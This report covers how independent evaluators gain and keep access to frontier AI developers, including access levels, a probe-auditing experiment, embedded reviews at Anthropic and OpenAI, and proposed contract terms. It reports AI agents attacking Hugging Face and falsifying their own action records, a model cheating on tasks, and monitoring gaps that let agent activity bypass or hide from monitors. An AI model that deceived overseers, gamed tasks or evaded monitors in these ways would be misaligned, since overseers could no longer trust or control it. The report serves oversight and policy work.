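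Nuclear plants and national banks need a license or charter to operate, which gives their regulators strong leverage, but American AI developers need no license to train a model. Nuclear inspectors can also check what they see against detailed technical rules, whereas embedded assessment still lacks standards, as OpenAI pointed out. Resident inspectors for AI would need both legal powers and clear standards to inspect against.

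### Why competition law offers little help

Antitrust law is unlikely to stop a dominant developer from withdrawing access it gave an evaluator voluntarily. In *Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands Skiing* (1985), the US Supreme Court did uphold a verdict against the owner of three of Aspen's four ski areas, which had pulled out of a joint lift ticket with the fourth and refused to sell its competitor tickets even at full price. But in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the court placed that case at or near the outer limit of antitrust liability, stressing that the Aspen company had given up profitable sales, apparently to weaken a competitor. A developer that stops giving METR free access gives up no sales, and METR doesn't compete with it. The evaluator would also have to prove that the developer had monopoly power, which is difficult while several companies offer comparable models. A company that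 sells its own safety tests might have a slightly better case if the developer sold them too, but a nonprofit would be unwise to spend money on this argument.

### What the nonprofit could do with these laws

None of these laws would require the developer to reopen the nonprofit's account in the hypothetical case. The nonprofit is not an auditor under the Illinois law or an expert appointed by the European Commission, and no American statute guarantees the ordinary API access it lost.

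The nonprofit's best approach is to read what the developer has published. If the developer's safety framework commits it to letting the nonprofit test each new model, the nonprofit can report the broken commitment to California's attorney general. If the developer signed the European code and cut off access because of a critical paper, the nonprofit can tell the AI Office that the developer retaliated. Either authority might press the developer, but neither has to act, and any fine would go to the government. The nonprofit would still need its contract or reliance claim to recover the researchers' pay.

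## Judging whether the access that remains is enough

The nonprofit in the invented case can at least show an authority that the developer closed its account. But a developer can follow every clause of an access agreement while slowing the evaluator's tests, replacing the model halfway through, or cutting the main evidence from the report. The evaluator then has to work out how much it can still honestly say about the model, and it needs a record of what it requested and received.

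### Signs that access has narrowed

Six changes can make access nearly useless without ending it, and an evaluator can keep a dated record of each.

| Change | Harm to the evaluation | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Low rate limits | Too few test runs for a reliable result | The limit in force, and planned and completed runs each week |
| Unannounced changes to the model | Early and late results describe different models | The version name on every run, and daily scores on a small fixed set of questions |
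| Missing checkpoints | No way to tell when in training a behavior appeared | Each checkpoint the developer promised, and the date it arrived |
| Little contact with staff | Nobody to explain gaps in the documents | Each request for a conversation, the answer, and who else attended |
| Late delivery | No time to analyze the material | Dates of request and delivery, and working days left |
| Broad redaction | Readers cannot see the evidence for a conclusion | Each passage removed, the reason given, and any conclusion that depended on it |

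A low rate limit affects an evaluation's results as well as its pace. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the UK AI Security Institute had models attack a simulated network. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. An evaluator limited to 10 million tokens would have underestimated the danger. OpenAI recommends describing such a score as a lower bound.

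Models normally change before release. Charnock and colleagues note that a model may change so much during a four-week test that the version the evaluator saw differs from the public one. The problem is that the evaluator doesn't know when this happens. A sudden jump in the daily scores suggests a new model or filter, but answers also vary by chance, so the evaluator should ask each question several times. It should also keep its own testing software fixed. When METR moved to new software, it reported the change and retested the models.

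A missing checkpoint matters most if the danger arises before release. Apollo Research points out that a misaligned model still in internal use might try to corrupt its successor. An evaluator who receives only the finished successor could easily miss this.

The effect of limited contact with staff is harder to record, because evaluators don't know what the people they never met would have told them. Sydney Von Arx told NPR that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI said that its assessors can ask the company for statements about things they learned informally. A log of those requests, and of requests to meet staff, would show whether the procedure works. A month of slow replies would be stronger evidence of a problem than a single one, because it is hard to explain as an accident.

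### Three proposed levels of access

An evaluator also needs a standard to compare its access with. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access for outside tests of dangerous abilities, called AL1, AL2 and AL3. Each level includes everything in the level below.

At AL1, evaluators can query the model, read its chain of thought, and switch the filters on and off. They also receive earlier checkpoints and a helpful-only version. The developer tells them the model's standing instructions, the tools it can use, the hazardous topics in its training data, and how its safeguards work. Evaluators have at least 20 business days, so a one-week test falls short of AL1. Charnock and colleagues think AL1 provides only basic assurance, suitable for a minor update or a model that poses little risk.

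AL2 adds grey-box access, the limited view inside the model. Evaluators can read word probabilities, train the model on their own data to see whether a hidden ability emerges, change how it chooses its next word, and read the filters' responses. The developer also describes its internal testing methods in detail. This level suits a model much more capable than the last one, and Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer this access now.

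AL3 adds white-box access, which lets evaluators alter the model's internal activity as well as examine it, train the model toward an objective they choose, and study the filters directly. They also get a detailed breakdown of the training data, the developer's full test reports, and more than 20 business days to work. Charnock and colleagues intend AL3 for models with very large jumps in ability, or for cases where the decision to release depends on the result. When they wrote, no outside evaluator had tried this kind of access on a closed model.

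The levels make some reductions in access easy to identify. An evaluator who could see one model's word probabilities and retrain it, but can only query the next model, has dropped from AL2 to AL1, even if the developer calls both arrangements "API access". More of one kind of access can partly compensate for less of another. For example, word probabilities reduce random variation, so a short test with them can be as informative as a longer one without them. But an evaluator who can only query a model may never find a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behavior, even if they can also read the entire training set.

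The scheme fits embedded assessment less well. The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI read the main model's raw reasoning and interviewed staff, but could not query that model. Their model access was below AL1, although they saw records that few outsiders see. The levels are also based on public documents and expert opinion, not on experiments that measured how much each kind of access improves an audit.

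### An experiment on access, queries and computing power

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) ran such experiments in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* Their auditor was a small neural network called a probe, which they trained on examples with known answers. They varied how deep the probe's access to a model went, how many queries it could use, and its size, which stood for computing power. They ran each combination 64 times with different random choices and looked for combinations that performed equally well. If few queries with deep access do as well as many queries with shallow access, an auditor can trade depth of access against number of queries.

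| | Fairness | Manipulation | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The auditor's task | Estimate the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups | Detect a developer passing off the model's answer to another input as the real one | Decide whether a language model's reply is a lie |
| Models | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B |
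| Number of queries | At least 4 and at most 100 for each estimate | From a single query up to 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 for each model |
| Size of the probe | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |
| Access, from least to most | Prediction, raw score, hidden layers | Prediction, raw score, hidden layers | Reply text, word probabilities, hidden layers |

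A classifier is a model that sorts cases into categories, such as loans to approve or refuse. Its hidden layers are the stages of calculation between the input and the output. The B in the language models' names stands for billions of parameters.

In the fairness task, the auditor estimates

gap = |average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 2|.

A model that gives one group an average approval score of 0.60 and another 0.45 has a gap of 0.15. A larger probe reduced the average error in estimates of this gap by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10. Access to the model's internals reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap depends entirely on the model's outputs, so an auditor who is refused internal access can largely compensate with more queries and a larger probe.

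Goyal and colleagues scored the other two tasks by AUROC, which is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen dishonest answer as more likely to be dishonest than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. On manipulation, an auditor with only the model's predictions could not get a probe above about 0.50, even with more queries or a larger probe, because the false answers were plausible in themselves. The raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output 0.06, and the one nearest the input 0.05. The layer between them added almost nothing. Where more queries helped, they did so only up to about 100 per model.

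In the lie task, language models judged whether simple statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive. Giving the probe the hidden layer nearest the output raised its score by 0.13 on average, and each layer further back added 0.01 or less. A probe given 3,000 transcripts but no hidden layers scored 0.90. With one hidden layer, it scored 0.92 on only 100 transcripts and 0.98 on 3,000. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

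Queries therefore made up for only part of the missing access, except on Mistral, where more transcripts could make up for the missing layers. Results on Mistral also kept improving with deeper access. An auditor who wants to detect lies might first ask for access to one layer, which a developer may find easier to grant than full access, but one layer may not be enough for every model.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not seen in training. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When the lie consisted of choosing a different answer from the one the model gave under neutral conditions, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, about the same as guessing. For most models and kinds of lies, training on more transcripts made the probes slightly worse at detecting unfamiliar kinds. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes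 had learned features specific to the lies they were trained on.

We can learn little from these results about how much access an evaluator needs at a frontier developer. The classifiers took five numbers as input and had three hidden layers, whereas a frontier model writes software and runs for days. The open language models are closer to frontier models, but the researchers knew which of the models' replies were lies. Someone auditing a new closed model would rarely have thousands of labeled lies to train a probe on, especially lies the model told without being instructed to. The probes also received genuine internal data, apart from the swapped answers, while an outside auditor may have to trust that the data the developer supplies is genuine.

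The experiments did not cover training records, monitoring systems or conversations with staff, all of which embedded evaluators depend on. Goyal and colleagues mention an earlier experiment that came somewhat closer, in which a team with a language model's weights and training data found an objective hidden in the model, while a team limited to the API did not. These results suggest that the access an evaluator needs depends on what it is trying to find out, so developers and evaluators should not copy the numbers into a contract.

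### Three weeks at Anthropic and six days at OpenAI

In March 2026, David Rein of METR spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. METR (2026) reported that Anthropic gave Rein substantial access and made staff available throughout.

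Rein found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic soon fixed. None severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Opus 4.6. He expected the monitoring to catch some attacks by a badly misaligned model within days or weeks, but not every attack.

Anthropic received Rein's full 26-page report, and some METR staff saw a redacted version. At first the public got only a short notice, which METR expanded in May with findings from its wider risk report, so few people could check how he reached his conclusions. He also examined only part of the company's defenses, and METR's published account doesn't mention any test of whether staff reviewed the monitors' warnings quickly enough. His findings cover the models and monitoring of early March, and developers often change both.

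In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR combined the exercise with tests of several companies' models, information from those companies and published research. It used all of this to judge whether AI agents could start running inside a company without anyone's knowledge or permission. The exercise alone, three weeks of one person's work, would have been weak support for such a broad claim.

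The attack on Hugging Face prompted that summer's review at OpenAI. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, with Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research, studied how the agents had behaved in the attack. They spent six days on site over three visits between July 29 and August 16, though they had planned only the first visit. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) lists the seven questions they had agreed with OpenAI, on matters such as the agents' instructions, reasoning and attempts at concealment. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behavior.

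The agreement left out three other topics from METR's proposal: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would do worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behavior. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and the company's plans to fix them. The report could therefore explain much of what the agents did, but it could not establish whether OpenAI was now safe. Mother Jones later objected to OpenAI's November assessments because the company had the final say over much of what outsiders would investigate.

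The investigators could not query the main model involved. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could request datasets but had no direct access to data on OpenAI's infrastructure. They spoke with nine researchers in some depth. OpenAI raised the investigators' rate limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million on the second visit and 400 million on the third. They used about $400,000 of free API credits, which few nonprofits could have paid for themselves.

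Late delivery affected the investigators' conclusions most. According to Redwood Research's timeline of the review, the full set of agents' messages arrived late on the last day of the first visit. The investigators wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions. They proposed collecting a broader set of data, but said they could go ahead without it if the report described the gaps. OpenAI chose to go ahead without it to save time.

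After the second visit, OpenAI confirmed that the roughly 285 transcripts the investigators had been studying contained only about 30% of the relevant agent activity. It then invited them back and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, including some they already had. The investigators learned only on this third visit that some agents had falsified parts of the records of their own actions.

The evaluators also checked whether they had enough transcripts. They picked 100 of the agents' messages at random, looked for each sender in the transcripts, and found the likely sender of 99. They concluded that the transcripts included the agents behind well over 95% of the messages and, allowing for gaps in individual transcripts, captured a little over 90% of the activity. Other evaluators could use the same method whenever a developer selects the records they receive.

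The volume of material also limited the investigation. Nobody could read about 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. Those agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It limited the published report to thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, although the private version had more than a hundred. Wijk and colleagues stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they described in the text. They also admitted that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in had influenced their decisions about drafting and redaction.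 They stood by their findings, but readers should take that admission seriously.

The two reviews took a similar amount of work on site, about 15 working days at Anthropic and 18 person-days at OpenAI, but their conclusions needed different evidence. Rein was looking for weaknesses, and one working example proves that a weakness exists, however much he didn't see. The team at OpenAI had to reconstruct an event involving hundreds of agents, so a missing transcript could have changed their account of it. Limited access weakens a finding that nothing went wrong more than a finding that something did.

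### Deciding what to report

To apply that distinction before it publishes, an evaluator should first write down the claim it means to assess, in words that evidence could prove false. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends building the whole assessment around developers' safety claims. "The filters block at least 999 of every 1,000 requests for help with a cyberattack" is specific enough to test, while "The model is safe" is too vague.

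The next step is to list the evidence the claim needs before asking what the developer will provide. OpenAI distinguishes claims about what a model can do, how well its safeguards hold up, and how it compares with another model. A test of safeguards should use the strongest attack a realistic opponent could mount. A comparison needs the same tasks, scoring and budget for both models.

The list should also include whatever would reveal a misleading score. METR's first analysis of GPT-5.4 suggested that it could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. People then reviewed the runs and found that the model had cheated on some tasks, which the scores alone didn't show. The estimate fell to about 6 hours. Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly if a high score might block its release. It still answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its reasoning showed signs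 that it suspected an alignment test, so the result was less reassuring than the answers alone would suggest.

The evaluator can then mark each item as complete, partial, late or missing, and for each gap, ask whether the absent evidence could reverse the answer. The developer's reason for withholding evidence helps determine whether it acted fairly, but even a good reason leaves the evaluator without that evidence. For example, OpenAI may have been right to restrict access to the model that attacked Hugging Face, but the investigators still could not test it.

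Suppose the developer in the invented case reopens the nonprofit's account with a much lower rate limit. The nonprofit wants to test the claim that the filters stop 999 of every 1,000 harmful requests. If it sends *n* randomly chosen harmful requests and the filters block them all, it can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. It therefore planned to send 3,000 requests, since 3/3,000 is one in 1,000. Under the new limit, it can send only 300 before its report is due.

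If the filters block all 300 requests, the nonprofit should narrow its claim. It can report that the failure rate is below about 1%, a claim ten times weaker than the developer's, and explain that the rate limit prevented a stronger test. If its requests did not include attacks by skilled hackers, it should say that too. But if ten of the 300 requests get through, the nonprofit can report that the advertised figure is almost certainly wrong, even with so few requests, because it would expect less than one failure if the figure were right.

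Suppose the daily scores jump after 150 requests, and the developer won't say whether it changed the filters or which version customers have. The nonprofit no longer knows what it tested, so it shouldn't report a conclusion about the product on sale. It should still publish that it tried to test the product, when the scores jumped, and what the developer declined to answer. Otherwise customers may assume that the nonprofit tested the product properly and found no problem.

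Withdrawing makes sense when the evaluator cannot honestly report the limits on its access. For example, if the developer demanded the right to delete the sentence about the rate limit and still planned to advertise an independent test, the nonprofit's name would make a weak test look strong. Apollo Research's right to describe such limits publicly, which it calls "meta-transparency", protects it from being used this way. An evaluator without that right should ask for it in writing and leave if the developer refuses. Before leaving, it should check what its confidentiality agreement lets it say about its reasons.

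## Writing terms that make access last

An evaluator has the most influence before it signs, while it can still refuse to have its name associated with a test. The agreement should begin by recording what each side gives, such as access in return for early warning of vulnerabilities, so the developer cannot later call the access a gift. It should also override the developer's standard online terms, which might otherwise let the developer end access on 30 days' notice.

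Published advice on the other clauses comes from groups with different interests. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the letter that Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers signed in September, sets out what evaluators want. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, described its members' practices in August 2025. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the think tank RUSI with support from Google, concentrates on security risks. Charnock and colleagues give the most detailed advice on contracts in their September 2026 paper on embedded assessments. Neither their recommended terms nor the evaluators' letter includes a notice period, so any figure for notice is a proposal to negotiate from, not an established standard.

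### Which models, and how much of them

If an agreement covers only "models the parties agree on from time to time", the developer can leave out its next release without breaching it. UA.News reports that OpenAI limited Apollo's access to agreed claims, specific models and set periods, so a model OpenAI finishes midway through the pilot may not be covered. A stronger clause names the current model and adds any later one that replaces it or clearly outperforms it on listed tests, including models the company uses only internally. The evaluator would receive each model at least 20 business days before release, the period the European code suggests for most tests.

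This clause commits the developer to sharing a model it has not yet built, and a late test could delay a launch. As a compromise, the developer could exclude a successor if it gave written reasons. Under either version, the UK AI Security Institute would have known in September 2026 whether Anthropic owed it a test of Mythos 5.1.

The advice conflicts most over depth of access. The Frontier Model Forum would give assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protect training data and model weights. Hurel and colleagues start from a similar security principle, least privilege, which gives each person access only to what their task requires. The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to have access to the same systems, data and offices as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and to be able to talk privately with staff. Charnock and colleagues mostly agree with the AI Evaluator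 Forum. They think developers should grant requests for further relevant information unless they have a specific reason to refuse, and should share that reason.

The two sides disagree about who has to justify a request. If the evaluator must show that it needs a record, it can't ask for one it doesn't know exists. METR's test at Anthropic in March 2026 illustrates the problem. Anthropic's monitoring covered only activity that its software labeled as coming from Claude Code, the company's coding tool, so changing one setting let an agent's activity bypass the monitors. METR said that some of the weaknesses would have been "highly non-obvious" without specific technical knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

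A weak access clause lets the developer share whatever information it considers appropriate. A strong one lists the systems, datasets and teams that the evaluator can reach. It also sets a deadline, such as three business days, for the developer to answer any further request and requires written reasons for a refusal. Answering these requests takes staff time, and a developer that answers too quickly might expose a secret. But written refusals would have shown outsiders exactly what Apollo and OpenAI disagreed about.

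### How long access lasts

Charnock and colleagues compare fixed, flexible and continuous assessments. A fixed assessment is easy to plan, but it normally ends on the set date even if the evaluators have just found something important. A flexible assessment continues until the evaluators have answered the agreed questions with enough confidence, so it needs a maximum length. In a continuous assessment, the evaluators stay to monitor changes to the systems and check whether repairs still work months later.

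They prefer continuous assessment because a developer's internal systems change so fast that a single review soon becomes outdated. The Frontier Model Forum describes a looser practice in which developers bring in assessors "at the times and depths" most likely to produce useful results. That leaves the schedule to the developer, and Charnock and colleagues warn that a developer who controls the schedule may invite evaluators mainly when it expects good results.

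Hurel and colleagues include "access persistence" among seven security risks of outside evaluation, and time-bound access among the principles behind their proposed protections. Time-bound access is compatible with continuous assessment, because an evaluator's login can expire long before its right to a new one does. For example, the developer could issue passwords that expire every night and renew them every morning for two years. The agreement should require the developer to renew them as long as the evaluator meets the listed security conditions.

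Most evaluators could reasonably propose a twelve-month term that renews automatically unless one side objects at least 90 days before it ends. A short pilot with a "possible extension" is much weaker, because the developer can decline to extend it. A longer term requires the developer to set aside desks, security staff and engineers' time even in months when little is happening. It may also bring the two sides too close, so Charnock et al. suggest that the evaluators' colleagues who do not work at the developer should periodically review the findings.

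The agreement also has to cover changes to the model during the term. A promise of "reasonable efforts" to announce them does little for an evaluator halfway through an experiment. A stronger clause would require the developer to keep one version available throughout each test, give ten business days' notice of planned changes, and report urgent ones the same day. The developer might have to run the old version alongside the new one for several weeks, but the evaluator would not mix results from two models.

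Some changes are large enough to justify a new review. Charnock and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on what would trigger one, such as a major increase in ability, wider access to tools, or a safeguard that fails. Only the developer can see many of these events, so the evaluator should also be able to inspect the developer's log of changes.

### Seven, 30 or 90 days' notice

If the developer may withdraw access without a reason, what the evaluator can finish depends largely on the length of notice. In the invented case, the nonprofit got seven days' notice and lost $135,000 paying idle staff and $40,000 on equipment. The table applies three proposed notice periods to the same facts.

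| Proposed notice | What the nonprofit could do | Burden on the developer | Idle pay | Equipment loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | Save its data and record which version it tested | Very small | $135,000 | $40,000 | $175,000 |
| 30 days | Complete one test of about 20 business days, with almost no time to write it up | A month of service and support | $100,500 | $40,000 | $140,500 |
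| 90 days | Finish an experiment, publish a report and prepare the researchers' next project | Three months of service, perhaps past the release of a newer model | $0 | $40,000 | $40,000 |

The middle row subtracts 23 more days of useful work at $1,500 a day. The last row assumes that the researchers work productively throughout the notice period and have another project ready when it ends. A strict count of days would leave about a week of idle pay ($10,500), but a team with three months' warning should be able to avoid that.

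Ninety days is therefore a sensible proposal for a year-long agreement. It also fits the quarterly reports that Charnock and colleagues recommend, since the evaluator could normally publish one more report before leaving. A developer that offers ordinary API access may find 90 days easy to provide because it already serves the model to other customers. A developer would have more reason to object if the evaluator works in its offices. In that case, 30 days on site followed by 60 days of remote access might be a fair compromise.

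Ninety days' notice makes no sense for a pilot like Transluce's, which lasts only six weeks. An evaluator in a pilot that short should ask the developer to give up its right to end the agreement without cause.

### Ending access for cause

A developer needs some way to remove an evaluator who steals secrets or ignores safety rules. A clause that lets it end access for any conduct it considers contrary to its policies or interests gives the evaluator little protection, so the contract should list the grounds for removal, such as a serious security breach, deliberate testing outside the agreed limits, fraud, or a conflict of interest that the evaluator refuses to address. The evaluator should have 30 days to fix any problem that can be fixed, and if it disputes the ground for removal, the developer should have to prove it.

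The agreement should also state which reasons do not justify ending access. The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators protected from retaliation for using reasonable methods, discovering information or reaching unflattering conclusions. Because motives are hard to prove, the agreement could include a presumption of retaliation if the developer ends access within 60 days of receiving a critical draft, unless the developer shows that it would have ended access anyway. The developer would lose some freedom to change its plans, and an evaluator might rush out a critical draft to keep its access. The presumption should therefore apply only to a draft that covers an agreed part of the assessment.

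### Emergencies and government orders

Emergency suspension should be fast, narrow and temporary. A clause that allows suspension "for security reasons" with no time limit could let the developer avoid every restriction on termination. A better clause would let the developer stop an affected test immediately but require written reasons within two business days and a review within seven days. The suspension would end after 14 days unless the developer shows that the danger remains. The agreement should add the lost days to the evaluator's term. These time limits are proposals.

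With this clause, a developer could have stopped the dangerous cyberattack tests of July 2026 immediately and left unrelated biological tests running. If someone stole an evaluator's password, the developer could replace it without removing the evaluator. The developer would have to write an explanation during an emergency, though two accurate sentences would be enough at first.

Access terms need a separate clause for government orders because a developer cannot promise to break the law. The clause should cover only binding orders, not requests like the one the White House made in September 2026. If the developer chooses to follow a request, it should give the same notice as for any other withdrawal. When it receives an order, it should stop only the access the order covers and tell the evaluator what that is, unless the law forbids telling them. It should also apply for any available license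 or exemption and restore access within five business days after the order ends.

The clause could also limit how many people lose access. Anthropic suspended access for all its customers under the June 2026 export order, although the order covered only foreign nationals. A small evaluation team and the developer could agree in advance on how to confirm which team members may keep access under such an order. The developer would have some extra paperwork, and its lawyers would have to accept a small risk of reading the order too narrowly.

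### Finishing the work and keeping the model

An agreement that requires the evaluator to delete everything on the day access ends can destroy nearly finished work. The risk is greater for an evaluator using the developer's equipment, because it could lose its notes when access ends. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes an exercise at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11, 2026, to which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher. Both researchers used OpenAI-issued devices that never left the company's premises.

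To prevent this, the agreement should let the evaluator finish any test it has started, or at least export the results. It should also require an independent custodian to keep a copy of the evaluator's notes, which the evaluator could consult under supervision to finish its report. Charnock and colleagues mention this kind of arrangement, called escrow, as one option for handling sensitive material. The developer would pay for the custodian and accept that some secrets remain outside its control, though the custodian would have to keep them confidential. If the evaluator lost access because it misused it, the custodian could let someone else finish the report.

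The evaluator will also need the model itself if anyone challenges its findings. If the agreement only links to the developer's public retirement schedule, the developer has committed only to a shutdown date. A stronger clause would require the developer to preserve the tested weights, along with the standing instructions, filters and settings, for three years after the final report, and to run the model again when someone has a specific result to check. According to the Frontier Model Forum, replicating a test may require a nearly identical model and records of the exact prompts and scoring rules, and the setting that controls how random the answers are can also affect the result.

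The main burden is running the model again, which takes computing power and an engineer's time. The parties could limit this to two weeks a year. If the model is too dangerous to share, the developer could run the test itself while the evaluator watches. Researchers would then avoid the difficulty that Codex's retirement caused.

### Control over what evaluators publish

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract that bars evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such clauses are common in technology but can be dangerous in AI evaluations, because information a developer considers confidential may also be evidence that its model is unsafe. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5, 2026. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to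 have progressed, though the company said it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators.

OpenAI told Reuters that it does not ask to approve the full text of reports and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions. Its agreement for the July pilot was more restrictive: OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose what OpenAI redacted. CNA reports that the reviewers had found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since patched the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes.

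A strong clause gives the evaluator control of the text and the developer a fixed time, perhaps ten business days, to request redactions. It should allow redactions only for a short list of reasons, such as security, trade secrets, personal privacy and customers' information. If the developer doesn't answer in time, the evaluator may publish. Evaluators can also follow SecureBio, which says whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions and doesn't let developers remove results merely because they are unfavorable.

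A developer under this clause has less time to catch a dangerous detail. It could ask for a single extension if publication would reveal a vulnerability it is still fixing. It may also worry about lawsuits, since a court could order someone to hand over documents the developer shared with an evaluator. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the evaluator notify the developer of such a demand where the law allows, and that the two seek confidential treatment for sensitive material.

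Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause that would let the developer block the findings as long as the public learned the assessment's purpose and dates. This might attract a nervous company to a first pilot, but an evaluator should be very reluctant to accept it, because readers could mistake the announcement of a review for a good result. They instead recommend detailed reports at least every quarter, with no right for the developer to suppress unfavorable findings.

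Publication may also be too slow if an evaluator finds something urgent. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators report first to a named senior employee responsible for safety, then take serious or unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body. The AI Evaluator Forum goes further, calling for prompt, unfiltered communication with the board. Going straight to the board seems better for a serious danger, because the senior employee might be responsible for the problem.

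### Safe harbor for agreed tests

A developer that says it "welcomes good-faith research" can still sue a tester or close the tester's account. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reports that many speakers at an October 2024 workshop wanted both legal and technical protection for outside evaluators. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who runs Humane Intelligence PBC, pointed out there that AI systems are harder to evaluate than ordinary software because their behavior varies by chance and their harms are hard to pin down. A safe harbor copied from a software company's bug-reporting program may therefore fail to protect much of what an AI evaluator does.

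In a strong clause, the developer authorizes the planned tests in writing and promises not to sue over them or over an honest mistake that the evaluator reports promptly. The developer also agrees to mark the evaluator's account so that automated filters don't suspend it, and to have a person check before anyone closes it. In July 2026, these terms could have protected a careful evaluator from losing its account over an approved cyberattack test. The protection should end if the evaluator deliberately goes outside the agreed limits.

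An account with fewer restrictions is a security risk for the developer because a thief could use it too. The developer also cannot waive other people's rights, so if a test damages a stranger's website, the stranger can still sue and a prosecutor can still bring charges. An evaluator that runs cyberattack tests should therefore ask the developer to share the cost of insurance and keep the tests off the open internet unless the work requires it.

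### Money and independence

Evaluators often depend on developers for money as well as access. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) compare this dependence to that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that overlooked signs of fraud while auditing Enron, which also paid it millions in consulting fees. They note that many AI evaluators are so small that one company's contracts matter a great deal to them.

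A clause offering credits "at the developer's discretion" lets the developer stop the work without formally ending access. The AI Evaluator Forum asks for funding that continues even if the findings are unfavorable, and rejects any payment that depends on the findings. The developer can meet both conditions most simply by paying an independent fund a year in advance. The fund would pay the evaluator on fixed dates, as long as the evaluator was doing the agreed work. The developer would have to commit cash early and would have less control over spending. An evaluator with its own donors may need only a guaranteed amount of computing power.

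Charnock and colleagues share the letter's objection to significant commercial ties between an evaluator and the developer it assesses. But they think excluding everyone with a past connection to a developer would be impractical, because so few people have the necessary expertise. They suggest disclosure, rotation of evaluators between reviews, and a waiting period before an evaluator takes a job at a company it assessed or at a competitor. One disadvantage of rotation for lasting access is that each new team has to learn the developer's systems.

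Disclosure helps only if the agreement covers the relevant ties. AEF-1, the forum's independence standard, includes a question about whether evaluation staff currently work for the developer or its direct competitors. Someone who recently left the company, or who has a job offer from it, could truthfully answer no, as Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. One person on METR's assessment of Anthropic before the company's stock listing was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Journals usually ask about recent ties as well as current ones. *PNAS*, for example, asks about the previous 48 months.

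An agreement could adopt the 48-month period, require evaluators to disclose job discussions immediately, and remove anyone in such discussions from the assessment. It should also cover evaluators' ties to competitors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. Bak-Coleman notes that no public information shows whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, but OpenAI and readers of the assessment would reasonably want to know.

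Developers worry that evaluators will take secrets to a competitor. According to Reuters, the parties have discussed having company employees watch embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. That ban should apply to individuals, not whole organizations. If METR could assess only one company, it would become much more dependent on that company's approval. Company observers should not sit in on interviews, because employees are unlikely to criticize their managers in front of a colleague.

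### Settling disputes and enforcing the agreement

A promise to "discuss disagreements in good faith" lets a developer put off resolving a dispute until the model is public. The agreement should name an independent technical expert who decides disputes about scope, redactions and suspensions within ten business days. Access should continue while a dispute is pending unless an emergency suspension applies. The developer would lose some control over its systems, so the expert should have security clearance and no power to order the release of model weights.

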